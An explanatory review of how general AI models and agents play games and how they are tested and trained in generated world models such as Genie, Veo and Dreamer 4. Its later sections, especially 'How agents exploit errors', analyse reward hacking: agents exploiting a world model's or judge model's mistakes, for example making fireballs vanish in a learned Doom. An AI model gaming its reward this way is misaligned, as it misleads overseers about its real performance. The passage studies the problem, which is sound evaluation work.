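*SIMA 2* calls this a "minor regression", which fits coding better than science. If the original model answered 70% of the science questions correctly, a relative loss of 19.5% would lower its score to about 56% and raise its share of wrong answers from 30% to 44%. The paper also says that reinforcement learning caused no significant further loss, but this training roughly doubled the loss in coding and recovered about two-fifths of the loss in mathematics.

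The losses look small compared with those in robot-control models the team cites, which lost the ability to hold a conversation after training only on actions.

Developers can also avoid much of the loss of reasoning ability caused by gameplay training if they use two models. In one demonstration, an unmodified Gemini Pro read a picture guide to building a campfire and sent SIMA 2 one instruction at a time, and together they built the campfire. Gemini Pro kept all its reasoning ability because it was never trained to use the controls.

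### Four agents finish Minecraft

*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes the run in which four Gemini agents defeated the game's final boss, the Ender Dragon. The four were copies of one general-purpose coding agent, and nobody assigned them roles.

The agents played through Mineflayer, an open-source library for programming Minecraft characters. An agent writes a short program, such as one that walks to certain coordinates and mines every piece of iron ore within 16 blocks. Mineflayer runs the program, using a plugin to plan routes around obstacles. The agent then reads a text report of its position, health, inventory and discoveries, or of the error that stopped the program, and writes another program. Half of the programs ran for less than 33.5 seconds. Mineflayer provides no strategy, so the agents had to work out what to do and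 in what order.

This way of playing suits a model that is good at programming. To reach the dragon, players have to find an underground stronghold, and a special item called an Eye of Ender flies towards it when thrown. One agent threw two from different places, recorded their positions every 50 milliseconds, and calculated where the two lines of flight crossed:

$$p_1+t_1u_1=p_2+t_2u_2,$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the starting points, $u_1$ and $u_2$ the directions, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ the distances to the crossing. The answer was 1.3 kilometres from the team's village and only 43 metres from the room it needed.

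The team killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. On average, each player died about every 11 minutes. The agents spent about 60% of their time reading and thinking while the game carried on, which probably contributed to the deaths.

The final fight took nearly 14 hours. Gemini 4 Argon learned a great deal about Minecraft in pretraining, but the agents were about 21 hours into the run before one of them pointed out that crystals on nearby pillars were healing the dragon. They then worked out how to climb the pillars and destroy the crystals. The agents also recorded lessons in a shared memory and reused each other's code. One fix for a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting appears in 655 programs. The victory therefore owes a lot to in-context adaptation and is weak evidence of how well the agents would have done on a first attempt at each step.

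Faldor and colleagues describe one run, on Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage and hunger can't kill a player. It was their first launch, not the best of several, but with one success in one attempt, the Wilson interval for the success rate runs from 21% to 100%. The agents also had a web search tool. None of their in-game programs used the web and their chat doesn't mention it, so the agents probably relied on what the model already knew. Faldor and colleagues say the run doesn't test "whether it can play a game it has never seen".

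### Why the interface changes the task

Through Mineflayer, an agent can read exactly which blocks and creatures are nearby, including blocks hidden behind rock. The agents could even read the dragon's internal state. Someone playing from the screen has to recognise the ore, centre it in view, walk up to it without falling into a hole, and hold down the mouse button long enough to mine it.

Suppose that fetching a piece of ore from the screen takes 200 small decisions, the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the attempt. It would succeed only

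$$0.99^{200}\approx13\%$$

of the time. Players can recover from many mistakes, so the real penalty is smaller. But an agent using Mineflayer can replace all 200 decisions with one command, and a model with poor aim loses nothing by it.

The two Gemini results differ in several other ways too:

| | Gemini in the SIMA 2 tests | Gemini 4 Argon in Minecraft |
|---|---|---|
| What the model received | Images of the screen | Text and exact game data |
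| What it produced | Key presses and mouse movements | Programs |
| Time allowed | As little as three seconds for some tasks | No fixed limit; it took 27 hours |
| Players | One | Four, sharing notes |
| Result | 3.2% or 7.0% of attempts | One success in one run |

The two results are compatible. The low scores show that the 2025 models couldn't control a character from the screen, though they might have known what the character should do. The Minecraft run shows that a much newer model can plan and recover from failure for more than a day when a library handles the movement. Finding out whether newer models still need gameplay training would require running Gemini 4 Argon on SIMA 2's tasks with a keyboard and mouse. Faldor and colleagues didn't do this, and they describe playing that way as much harder.

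Whether a developer needs to train a model on gameplay depends largely on the game. A strong general model may need no gameplay training if the game has a library like Mineflayer. Most commercial games have no such library, so SIMA 2 and Lumine play from the screen.

Some interfaces help the model even more. Faldor and colleagues mention a community project in which a single Claude Opus 5 agent killed the dragon on Normal difficulty by calling 37 high-level Minecraft tools. Because the tools were high-level, they account for some of the skill shown in that run.

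### Standard games, and learning from demonstrations

BALROG tests general-purpose models on established game environments, ranging from BabyAI, a grid world on which Gato trained, to NetHack, a very difficult dungeon game with procedurally generated levels. According to *BALROG*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, each model attempts a task 5 to 25 times with different random seeds and receives a description of the valid actions. It therefore doesn't have to discover the controls. BALROG's developers still found that models had only some success on the simpler tasks and struggled with NetHack, especially when playing from images. The difficulty with images fits the SIMA 2 team's results.

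*VideoGameBench* tested whether models could complete commercial games from the 1990s using only the screen and a short description of the goals and controls. In 2025 the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 0.48% of the benchmark in real time. It completed only 1.6% in a version that paused while the model generated its response, so slow responses were not its only problem. Models have improved a lot since then, and these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

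A more recent test shows that a model can pursue the right goal and still play badly. Epoch AI had models play the card game *Earthborne Rangers*, in which fatigue uses up a player's deck and shortens the day. An expert takes about 0.6 points of fatigue per round, while random play results in 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both from the first half of 2026, took 2.1. The models often pursued objectives recklessly and failed to improve at basic tactics.

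How far the models fall short of the expert depends on the unit. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the expert scores 1, the models score 0.48 for fatigue per round. But fatigue matters because it limits the number of rounds, and the models' score for rounds per day is only 0.25, based on 7.7 rounds for the models, 5.3 for random play and 15 for the expert.

Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues (2025) tested in *LMAct* whether demonstrations help general models with unfamiliar games. They gave the models, whose contexts can hold far more than Gato's could, up to 512 complete expert episodes of simple tasks, including Atari games, chess, grid worlds and control of a simulated cheetah. The models rarely reached the expert's level, and extra demonstrations often made little difference, although some models improved steadily on a few tasks. The models were from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5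 Pro, so newer ones may do better. JAT had similar trouble with the demonstrations it received.

### ARC-AGI-3

The games in *ARC-AGI-3* are designed to be unfamiliar. Each shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. A player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to select a cell, and nothing happens until the player acts. There are no instructions and no stated goal, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Every game has at least six levels, starting with an easy introduction, and later levels require the player to combine what it has learned. To score well, a model therefore has to adapt in context to a new game.

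The test measures efficiency as well as success. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the human reference at launch was the second-best of ten first-time players. The score for a completed level is

$$\min\left\{1,\left(\frac{\text{human's number of actions}}{\text{model's number of actions}}\right)^2\right\}.$$

A model that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. A very low total can include levels that the model solved inefficiently, and 100% means matching the human reference, which may not be perfect play.

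When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% in November, with the best Google and Anthropic models above 97%.

These scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. A provider adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The standard scores for the last three models below come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

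| Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The OpenAI and Gemini models got their highest scores with an adapter. ARC Prize doesn't name the harness used for Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7% score. Gemini 4 Argon, the model that finished Minecraft, scores about half as high when it can't carry its reasoning from one move to the next.

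The adapter is a fair aid for testing whether a model can master an unfamiliar game, because it contains no information about the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, takes a similar view. He rules out harnesses built for the test but accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use. The standard harness is still better for comparing developers, because all their models play under the same conditions.

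GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. It turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state. Smaller models have done well by writing code, as the Minecraft agents did. ARC Prize gave its first mid-year prize to Tufa Labs for a small open-source model that plays by writing and running Python. Tufa Labs later won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%, according to Faisal.

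These results are strong evidence that general models can learn the rules of unfamiliar games. The ARC Prize Foundation deliberately kept the controls simple and designed the games to wait for the player's input, so even a model that scored 100% could have the weakness that the SIMA 2 team found and be unable to hit a deer in Valheim.

The best models may also have had relevant practice. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could target puzzles of this type by having a model invent more of them, checking its solutions automatically, training it on the successful reasoning, and repeating this millions of times. The ARC Prize Foundation believes leading models had such dense training on the format of its two earlier tests, whether or not their developers intended it.

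The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Claude Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a Witness game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

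Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on similar puzzles, but Witness can't show what Anthropic trained on, and the models that now score near 100% are newer. If their developers did use such puzzles, the models have had a form of gameplay training, and part of their success would be evidence that such training helps.

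## Generated worlds and what has been tested in them

A generated world is an interactive environment that a world model produces frame by frame, without a game engine. The world model is a neural network that predicts the next frame from what it has observed and the player's action. Generated worlds are attractive for testing because an agent can't have trained on a level that doesn't exist until the test begins. Google DeepMind has shown SIMA agents following instructions in worlds made by its Genie models, but without measuring how often they succeed. Robotics researchers have checked whether scores in a generated world match scores in the real one.

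### How a world model makes the next frame

Suppose a player faces a red door and presses W to walk forward. Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues (2024), in *Genie 2*, describe a world model that responds roughly as follows:

1. An encoder compresses the frames so far into small grids of numbers, called latent frames.
2. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, receives the past latent frames and the key press.
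3. Starting from random noise, the model removes the noise bit by bit until a new latent frame is left.
4. A decoder turns this latent frame into a picture in which the door is slightly closer.

The new frame joins the history and the process starts again. If $z_t$ is the latent frame at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action, the model draws

$$z_{t+1}\sim p_\theta(z_{t+1}\mid z_1,\dots,z_t,a_t).$$

Genie 2 learned these probabilities from a large collection of videos, and nobody programmed in a rule that doors look bigger up close. It uses classifier-free guidance to make the picture respond more strongly to the keys, the same technique SIMA uses to strengthen the effect of its instructions.

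A game engine keeps a record $s_t$ of everything in the world, updates it by fixed rules, and only then draws the picture:

$$s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t),\qquad \text{picture}=\text{draw}(s_{t+1}),\qquad \text{success}=g(s_{t+1}).$$

In an ordinary simulator, when the player opens a door, its record changes from "closed" to "open" and stays that way however long the player is gone. A test program can read that record. In a generated world, the door is open only because recent frames show it open. If the player leaves and comes back, the network has to reproduce the open door from older frames, and a program has no record to check. *RoboScape* (2025) illustrates this difference, since it tested robot policies in both an ordinary simulator and a world model. The simulator reported each success automatically, but people had to judge the generated videos.

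Keeping earlier places consistent is also difficult for the network. Genie 3 runs at 24 frames per second, so redrawing a place the player left a minute ago means using information from 1,440 frames back, in real time. Small errors build up too, because every generated frame becomes part of the input for the next.

### Genie 2, Genie 3 and Genie 4

*Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) introduced the first Genie model that people could play in real time at full quality. Genie 2 had a real-time version, but its image quality was lower than in the published videos. *Genie 4* (Google DeepMind) presents the current model, which lets users change the generated world by typing while they play.

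| | Genie 2 (December 2024) | Genie 3 (August 2025) | Genie 4 (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | Keyboard and mouse | Navigation, plus typed events such as a change of weather | Navigation, plus live typed changes to the scene, camera and characters |
| Stated duration | Up to a minute, mostly 10–20 seconds | A few minutes | A few minutes |
| Stated memory for things out of view | Some, with no figure | About one minute | No figure |

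A Genie 3 session can last several minutes, but the model's memory of the world is shorter, so an agent that returns to a chest after three minutes may find it gone. Google was less optimistic in its talk at the 2026 Game Developers Conference than in the launch announcement. According to TechSpot's report of the talk, Genie 3 keeps a world consistent for around a minute before the scene breaks down. The Indian Express gives a limit of two minutes for Genie 4, double that of its predecessor.

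Parker-Holder and Fruchter list five limits for Genie 3. Agents can perform only a narrow range of actions themselves, several independent characters don't interact reliably, depictions of real places aren't accurate, text is often illegible unless the description includes it, and sessions are short. Google DeepMind repeats the last four for Genie 4 and adds that objects can drift or change, especially in long sessions or when the player moves around a lot. In one of the outtakes in Genie 2's announcement, a ghost appears in a garden although the player has done nothing.

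*WorldRoamBench* (Xu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) independently measured some of these weaknesses by testing Genie 3 and about ten other models on 10 to 60 seconds of continuous movement. None was reliable at following the controls, maintaining picture quality, simulating physics and remembering places. Memory deteriorated most as runs got longer, and models sometimes let the player walk through solid obstacles.

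*SceneMemBench* (2026) shows how a world can seem familiar on a return visit and still be wrong. In a test that involves moving forward and looking back, Genie 3 scored 0.80 out of 1 for keeping the same objects but only 0.30 for keeping their geometry. An agent might recognise the house it had passed and still find the door on the wrong side. (The score also depends on how well the model follows the controls, so memory may not explain the whole loss.)

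Smooth visuals are weak evidence that a generated world is stable. The review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends separate checks for visual continuity, a consistent layout from every angle, objects that keep their identity, and actions that always have the same consequences. *MemoBench* (2026) found that some world models scored well on consistency because they hardly moved the camera, so objects never left the frame. When objects did have to disappear and come back, no model it tested scored above 0.6.

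### SIMA in Genie worlds

The Genie 2 team had an image generator draw a forest with two cabins, one with a red door and one with a blue door. Genie 2 turned the picture into a playable world, and SIMA opened whichever door it was told to. In a cave with three archways, SIMA followed instructions to go up the stairs, to the plants or to the middle door.

As Abi Raad and colleagues recommend, only the instruction changed between attempts from the same picture. An agent choosing an opening at random would get all five right with probability

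$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^2\times\left(\tfrac13\right)^3=\tfrac{1}{108}.$$

Parker-Holder and colleagues don't say how many attempts they made. If they made only these five, luck is an unlikely explanation, but a team that makes enough attempts can find five good videos of almost any agent. Parker-Holder and colleagues also told SIMA to turn around and to go behind the house, but they did this to test whether Genie 2 could keep its world consistent.

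Parker-Holder and Fruchter gave a recent version of SIMA several goals in each of a number of worlds generated by Genie 3. The agent pursued them by sending navigation actions to Genie 3. Genie 3 received only these actions, so it could not use the goals to shape what happened in the world.

The SIMA 2 team then tried its agent in photorealistic natural and urban scenes, where it could navigate to particular points of interest. This test was zero-shot, unlike the team's later experiment in which SIMA 2 practised inside Genie 3. *SIMA 2* describes the evaluation as qualitative and the result as a "proof-of-concept", and reports no success rate.

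Google DeepMind has shown no such test for Genie 4. It had Gemini 4 Argon write a step-by-step plan for a robot task, which Genie 4 received as captions while generating the video. This shows a language model directing a simulation, but it doesn't test a robot policy, because the world model can draw the robot carrying out each caption without any policy choosing the movements.

### What a success rate would have required

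The team could have measured a success rate for Genie 3, though doing so would have been expensive. It would have needed to choose a list of worlds and instructions before seeing the results, make a fixed number of attempts at each, and judge the outcomes. The automatic checks it used in ordinary games don't work here, because Genie has no internal record of the world and its on-screen text is often illegible. Instead, people could have judged the videos, as they did for some of the commercial games, or the team could have used a model trained to imitate their judgements.

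Judges would also need a rule for attempts that fail because the generated world changed. Suppose an agent would reach its goal 60% of the time in a stable world, but in one attempt in five the target vanishes or changes first. If these changes are independent of whether the agent would have succeeded, the measured rate is $0.6\times0.8=48\%$, and the missing 12 percentage points are due to Genie rather than the agent. Genie can also raise the success rate. An agent told to find a bridge may walk along a river until the world model generates one, since rivers in videos often have bridges.

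Comparing two agents is harder still, because the parts of a generated world that are out of view don't exist until an agent goes there. Two agents that start from the same picture may therefore end up with different tasks, whereas in an ordinary game both can start from the same saved position and face the same map. A fair comparison would need many runs from each picture, ideally with people and an agent that receives no instructions as baselines.

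Even with these precautions, the test would measure only part of what people want from transfer. It tests visual novelty well, because the scenes are new and no walkthroughs of them can exist. But photorealism was new only relative to SIMA 2's gameplay training, since Gemini, its underlying model, had surely been trained on many photographs of streets and forests. The controls were also familiar.

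Generated worlds mostly can't support games with fixed rules. If crafting an axe takes three stones, a game engine counts the stones, whereas a world model has only pictures of the player picking them up. It might produce the axe after two stones, or lose a stone when the player looks away. Long tasks, such as the story missions that Lumine completed, are impossible for now because a Genie session lasts only a few minutes. These limits help explain why the task in nearly all the demonstrations is to walk to something visible.

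### Whether generated scores match real ones

Unlike a generated forest, a generated robot table can be compared with a real original. Researchers can run the same robot policies in both and see whether the scores agree. An early study, *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025), found that testing policies in a world model ranked them correctly. The model reproduced the arm's movements well, but it reproduced what happened to the objects less accurately.

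The largest test from Google DeepMind is *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). The team trained Veo 2, a video generator, further on robot recordings to predict what four cameras would show after each planned movement. In this simulator, they ran eight versions of a two-armed robot's policy on five tasks, such as putting a bar into a lunch bag. People scored the eight-second videos, and the team compared the scores with real runs of the same 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Including later tests, the study used more than 1,600 real trials.

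The simulator ranked the eight policy versions correctly but predicted lower success rates than they achieved in reality. The team also edited the starting images to add an unfamiliar object, a distracting soft toy or a coloured cloth, then built the same scenes in reality. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that a new object to pick up would reduce performance most and a soft toy least. The videos also showed why new objects were difficult, with the robot reaching for a familiar banana when told to put a pink brush in a bowl.

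Two numbers summarise the agreement across these changes. The Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the generated and real scores lie on a rising straight line, was 0.86. The mean maximum rank violation was 0.06, where 0 means no ranking errors. It is calculated from the real success rates $R_i$ as

$$\text{MMRV}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j\,|R_i-R_j|\cdot[\,i\text{ and }j\text{ are in the wrong order}\,],$$

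where the bracket is 1 if the simulator puts the pair in the wrong order and 0 if not.

These numbers may make the simulator look more accurate than it is. In a hypothetical example, a robot succeeds 60% of the time with a soft toy on the table, 50% with a coloured cloth and 30% with a new object. A simulator that predicts 35%, 40% and 20% would have a correlation of 0.84 and a rank violation of 0.07, close to the Veo results, even though it puts the two easier conditions in the wrong order and underestimates the best score by 25 points. A high correlation supports using the simulator to compare policies or conditions, but doesn't show that its predicted success rates are accurate.

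Generated worlds can also be too easy, so a user cannot correct the score by assuming that they are always too hard. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both world models made the tasks too easy, although the comparison used only five real attempts per task and policy. The most worrying error is a hallucinated success, in which the robot misses an object but the video shows it succeeding. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports that such errors caused large gaps between generated and real scores in other world models, while its own model reached a correlation of 0.88.

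*DreamTrue* (2026) measured how this affects weak policies. Its comparison was with a conventional simulator instead of a real robot. The baseline world model's scores followed the line

$$\text{generated rate}=0.919\times\text{true rate}+0.087.$$

A policy with a true success rate of 80% would appear to succeed 82% of the time, and one with a true rate of 10% would appear to succeed 18% of the time. Extra training to make the model follow the robot's actions more faithfully reduced the average error from 12.9 percentage points to 7.1. Agents in unfamiliar games often have low success rates, so a similar bias in Genie would matter most for the agents that people want to test there.

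The best agreement comes from an easier kind of test. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies, with GPT-5 judging the videos. The world model received each policy's sequence of actions and only had to predict the result, so the policy never had to respond to generated images. SIMA responds to them continuously in a Genie world, where a small mistake in one frame can change the agent's next action and therefore the frames that follow.

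Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this harder case in *GigaWorld-1*, using 324,000 generated segments joined into episodes of about 20 to 30 each. Small errors sometimes grew enough to reverse the verdict on a policy, and models that made convincing short clips weren't necessarily reliable over 40 seconds. Some standard measures of video quality were misleading. A frozen picture, for example, scores very well for background stability even though it doesn't respond to the robot's actions.

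They also tested automatic judges. An ordinary vision-language model's ratings of physical contact correlated slightly negatively with people's scores for how well the videos matched reality. Another model, trained on human ratings, gave exactly the same score as people on a four-point scale for 88% of more than 5,000 videos. A similar judge could make it practical to measure success rates in Genie worlds, but somebody would first have to collect human ratings of agents there.

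The robot results may not apply to Genie, because the world models in those tests had trained on similar robots and tasks. Even for robots, the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the generated world. Google DeepMind could run a more direct test by starting Genie from screenshots of Valheim and comparing SIMA 2's success at simple navigation there with its success in the game itself. It doesn't appear to have published such a comparison.

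## Training agents inside generated worlds

A generated world can also be a place for an agent to practise. A developer can create another street or forest just by describing it, whereas each commercial game that SIMA 2 trained on required a licence and recordings of people playing. For robots, practice in a generated kitchen breaks no plates. Reports of such training tend to run together three different claims:

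- The agent improves in the generated worlds where it practised.
- The improvement carries over to other generated worlds.
- The improvement carries over to an environment that no world model generated, such as an ordinary game or a real kitchen.

Comparing an agent's scores before and after training can show that it improved in the generated worlds it practiced in. Showing that the improvement carries over to other generated worlds requires holding some back from training. But the same world model usually generates both sets, so its errors about how things behave will probably appear in both. An agent that had learned to exploit those errors would do well in every generated world but badly elsewhere, and only a test outside the generated worlds can rule this out.

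### SIMA 2's self-improvement loop

The SIMA 2 team built a system that lets the agent practise in a new world without recordings of people playing there. It works as follows:

1. A Gemini model called the task setter proposes a task that the agent can probably achieve from its current position.
2. SIMA 2 attempts the task.
3. Another Gemini model, the reward model, watches the video and scores the attempt from 0 to 100. Its written rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
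4. The team trains the agent on the scored attempts, and the improved agent starts again.

The task setter can also receive the agent's recent results and choose more tasks of the kind it does badly.

The team first tried this in ASKA, an ordinary game, so the results there test the loop but not the use of generated worlds. To see whether the agent could improve at given tasks, the team replaced the task setter with a fixed list, which included gathering berries, sleeping in the shelter and opening the menu of a workshop hut. At the start, SIMA 2 succeeded on less than a quarter of the tasks. (It scored about 15% in the team's earlier ASKA tests, but those used different scoring.) After several rounds of training, it scored above 50 on every task, and its average passed that of people with at least several hours' experience of the game. It had learned, for example, to find a rain collector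 and to put out a campfire.

SIMA 2 had practised these tasks, so the result shows that it can learn from its own attempts, but not that it can transfer what it learned to other tasks. A score above 50 on every task also doesn't necessarily mean that every attempt succeeded. If each task's score is an average over attempts, four attempts scoring 90, 80, 30 and 20 would give 55, although two of them failed.

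The team then ran the full loop and told the task setter to concentrate on skills that help a player advance. The agent had trouble with ASKA's crafting menu but learned to use it after the task setter gave it extra practice. To test the result, a person gave the agent instructions for working through the game's technology tree, the order in which tools and buildings become available. The agent built a shelter within an hour and got much further than SIMA 2 had before the practice.

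### Practice in Genie 3

The team had SIMA 2 practise in urban scenes generated by Genie 3, then tested it in natural ones. Most tasks involved finding an object, such as a lollipop in a candy store during practice or a red mushroom in the test. The agent's scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks.

These results support the claim that an agent can improve inside generated worlds and carry that improvement over to other generated worlds. A forest looks very different from a candy store, so the agent can't simply have memorised the practice scenes. But the controls, type of task and world model stayed the same, much as XLand's tests kept the same controls and generator.

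Genie 3's worlds may also contain patterns that an agent can learn. For example, if Genie 3 tends to put a requested object in front of any agent that walks steadily forward, doing so would raise the score in the candy store and in the forest but wouldn't help in ASKA. Nothing in *SIMA 2* suggests that this happened, but the experiment couldn't have detected it. The paper reports no test of the Genie-trained agent in ASKA, in any of its ten training environments or anywhere else outside Genie.

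The paper fairly describes the experiment as a "preliminary working example". The announcement of *SIMA 2* calls it "a major milestone toward training general agents across diverse, generated worlds", a claim that is harder to justify without evidence that the practice helps anywhere else.

### One kind of model gives both the reward and the score

A Gemini reward model scored SIMA 2 during training and also produced the team's reported scores for the fixed ASKA tasks and the Genie 3 worlds. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, training can teach the agent behaviour that triggers them.

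A simplified example shows how much difference this could make. Suppose attempts vary in true quality with a standard deviation $\sigma_q$ of 20 points. The reward model's errors have a standard deviation $\sigma_e$ of 10 points and depend on something the agent does, such as ending with the camera pointed at the target. If quality and error are independent and follow bell curves, and the agent learns to reproduce the attempts with high scores, the real share of its improvement is

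$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}=\frac{400}{400+100}=80\%.$$

A gain of 25 points would then contain 20 points of real improvement. If the errors varied as much as the quality, only half the gain would be real. Scoring the finished agent with the same reward model wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model would make the same mistakes again. (Errors that change at random from one viewing to the next are less of a worry, since the agent can't learn to cause them.)

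The team adjusted the rubric until the scores agreed with people's choices between pairs of recorded attempts. This makes it less likely that the reward model was badly wrong at the start, but the dataset was small, and agreement on those recordings doesn't guarantee agreement on behaviour the agent develops later.

The shelter in ASKA is better evidence, because a player can build one only by gathering the materials and using the right menus, whatever score the reward model gives. At least some of the improvement in ASKA was therefore real. However, a person chose the steps, and there was no similar check in Genie 3. The team already had ASKA tests scored from on-screen messages, but *SIMA 2* doesn't report the improved agent's score on them.

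The comparison with experienced players in ASKA has the same weakness, because the reward model also scored the recordings of their play. A player who stops to look around may lose points for unnecessary actions, even if they complete the task.

### Dreamer 4 returns to the real game

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent, Dreamer 4, in a generated version of Minecraft and then tested it in the real game. Genie 3 lacks such a test. Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and had no access to the game during training.

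The training had three stages. First, the researchers trained a two-billion-weight world model of Minecraft on the recordings. Next, they trained the same network to predict what a player would do in each of 20 tasks and when the player would earn a reward. This gave them a behaviour-cloned policy and a reward model.

In the third stage, the policy practised inside the world model. Each imagined attempt began from a moment in the recordings. The policy chose an action, the world model predicted what would happen, and the reward model scored it. Since an imagined attempt is short, another part of the network estimated the rewards that would follow after it ended. At each step $t$, the software calculated the advantage

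$$A_t=R_t-v_t,$$

where $v_t$ is the reward the network expected from that point and $R_t$ is a better estimate based on what happened next. Actions with a positive advantage became more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A penalty discouraged the policy from moving too far from its imitation of human players.

Hafner and colleagues tested the agent in 1,000 randomly generated worlds of the real game. The agent started each one with nothing and had 60 minutes to get a diamond. A fixed series of prompts led it through the intermediate tasks. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes to get a diamond, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

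Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of 1,000 worlds and an iron pickaxe in 29%. It obtained a diamond in 0.7% (95% interval 0.3% to 1.4%). This was an advance, because no earlier agent had obtained diamonds after learning from recordings alone, but the iron pickaxe is better evidence of what the agent could do reliably. A behaviour-cloning agent built on Gemma 3, a general-purpose Google model, learned from the same recordings and made an iron pickaxe in 11% of worlds.

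Hafner and colleagues also compared Dreamer 4 with its own policy from before the imagined practice. This isolates the effect of practice better than the comparison with Gemma 3, where the two agents use different networks. Practice made the agent more successful and faster, and helped most with the hardest items. This is good evidence that improvement in a generated world can carry over to a real game.

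The evidence from Dreamer 4 covers only one game, however. Its world model and policy both learned from Minecraft, and only the maps were new in the test. The results are therefore no evidence that practice in generated worlds helps an agent in a game it has never encountered.

One of the team's experiments suggests that a world model may need videos of a place, but few recorded actions, before an agent can usefully practise there. The researchers gave the model videos of Minecraft's three dimensions, but recorded actions only for the ordinary Overworld. In the other two, which look very different, the model achieved 76% to 80% of the benefit of having all the recorded actions, depending on the measure. When they trained it without videos of the Nether, Minecraft's underworld, its predictions there were poor.

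### Policies trained in a frozen world model

The earlier Dreamer agent described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) obtained Minecraft diamonds without any human recordings, but it played the real game for up to 100 million steps. An important difference is that its world model kept learning from this new experience.

Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, reproduced five agents of this type. They then froze each agent's world model at the end of training, trained a new policy entirely inside it, and tested that policy in the real game. Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21.

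| World model | Original agent, which also used the real game | New policy, trained only in the frozen world model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Four of the five original agents played well, but no new policy trained inside their world models did. In the generated games, the ball sometimes vanished or reversed direction for no reason. The researchers repeated the experiment in 26 Atari games with every world model except DIAMOND, and the new policies did worse in 22 to 26 of the games. The researchers trained each agent only once, but a result this consistent is unlikely to be luck.

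Lu and colleagues suggest that a world model needn't be accurate everywhere if new experience from the real game keeps correcting it near what the agent is currently doing. Their test partly supported this. When they froze the world model during training, two of the agents clearly got worse, but Simulus did not.

Dreamer 4's world model was also fixed during practice, yet its agent did well in the real game. Unlike the Pong policies, the agent began by imitating people and stayed close to their play. Its world model had also learned from thousands of hours of recordings, compared with 100,000 steps for each Pong model. It's not clear which of these advantages was decisive.

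### How agents exploit errors

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent in 2018 to avoid fireballs inside a learned version of the shooter Doom. The agent found a way to make the fireballs disappear, which is impossible in the real game.

Such an agent needs no intention to cheat. Reinforcement learning favours whatever raises the estimated reward $\hat J$ of a policy $\pi$, and in a generated world with a model as judge, this estimate has three parts:

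$$\hat J(\pi)=J(\pi)+e_{\text{world}}(\pi)+e_{\text{judge}}(\pi).$$

Here $J$ is the reward the policy would earn in the real environment, and the other two terms are the errors of the world model and the judge. Suppose a robot can pick up a cup by the handle, which works 50% of the time both in reality and in the generated world. It can also knock the cup over, which never works in reality, but the generated video shows the cup jumping into the gripper 70% of the time, so training will favour knocking it over. When SIMA 2 practised in ASKA, only the judge could be wrong, but in Genie 3 the world model could be wrong too.

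A fixed world model also becomes less reliable as the agent trains. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* explains that this happens because the model fails most often in the situations the agent reaches after its policy changes.

Better visual quality alone doesn't make a world model follow a game's rules. *StatePlay* (2026) describes a game world model that scored below 50% for following the rules, even though its visual quality was well above that of most competitors. The paper's remedy is to make the model predict the game's internal state along with each frame.

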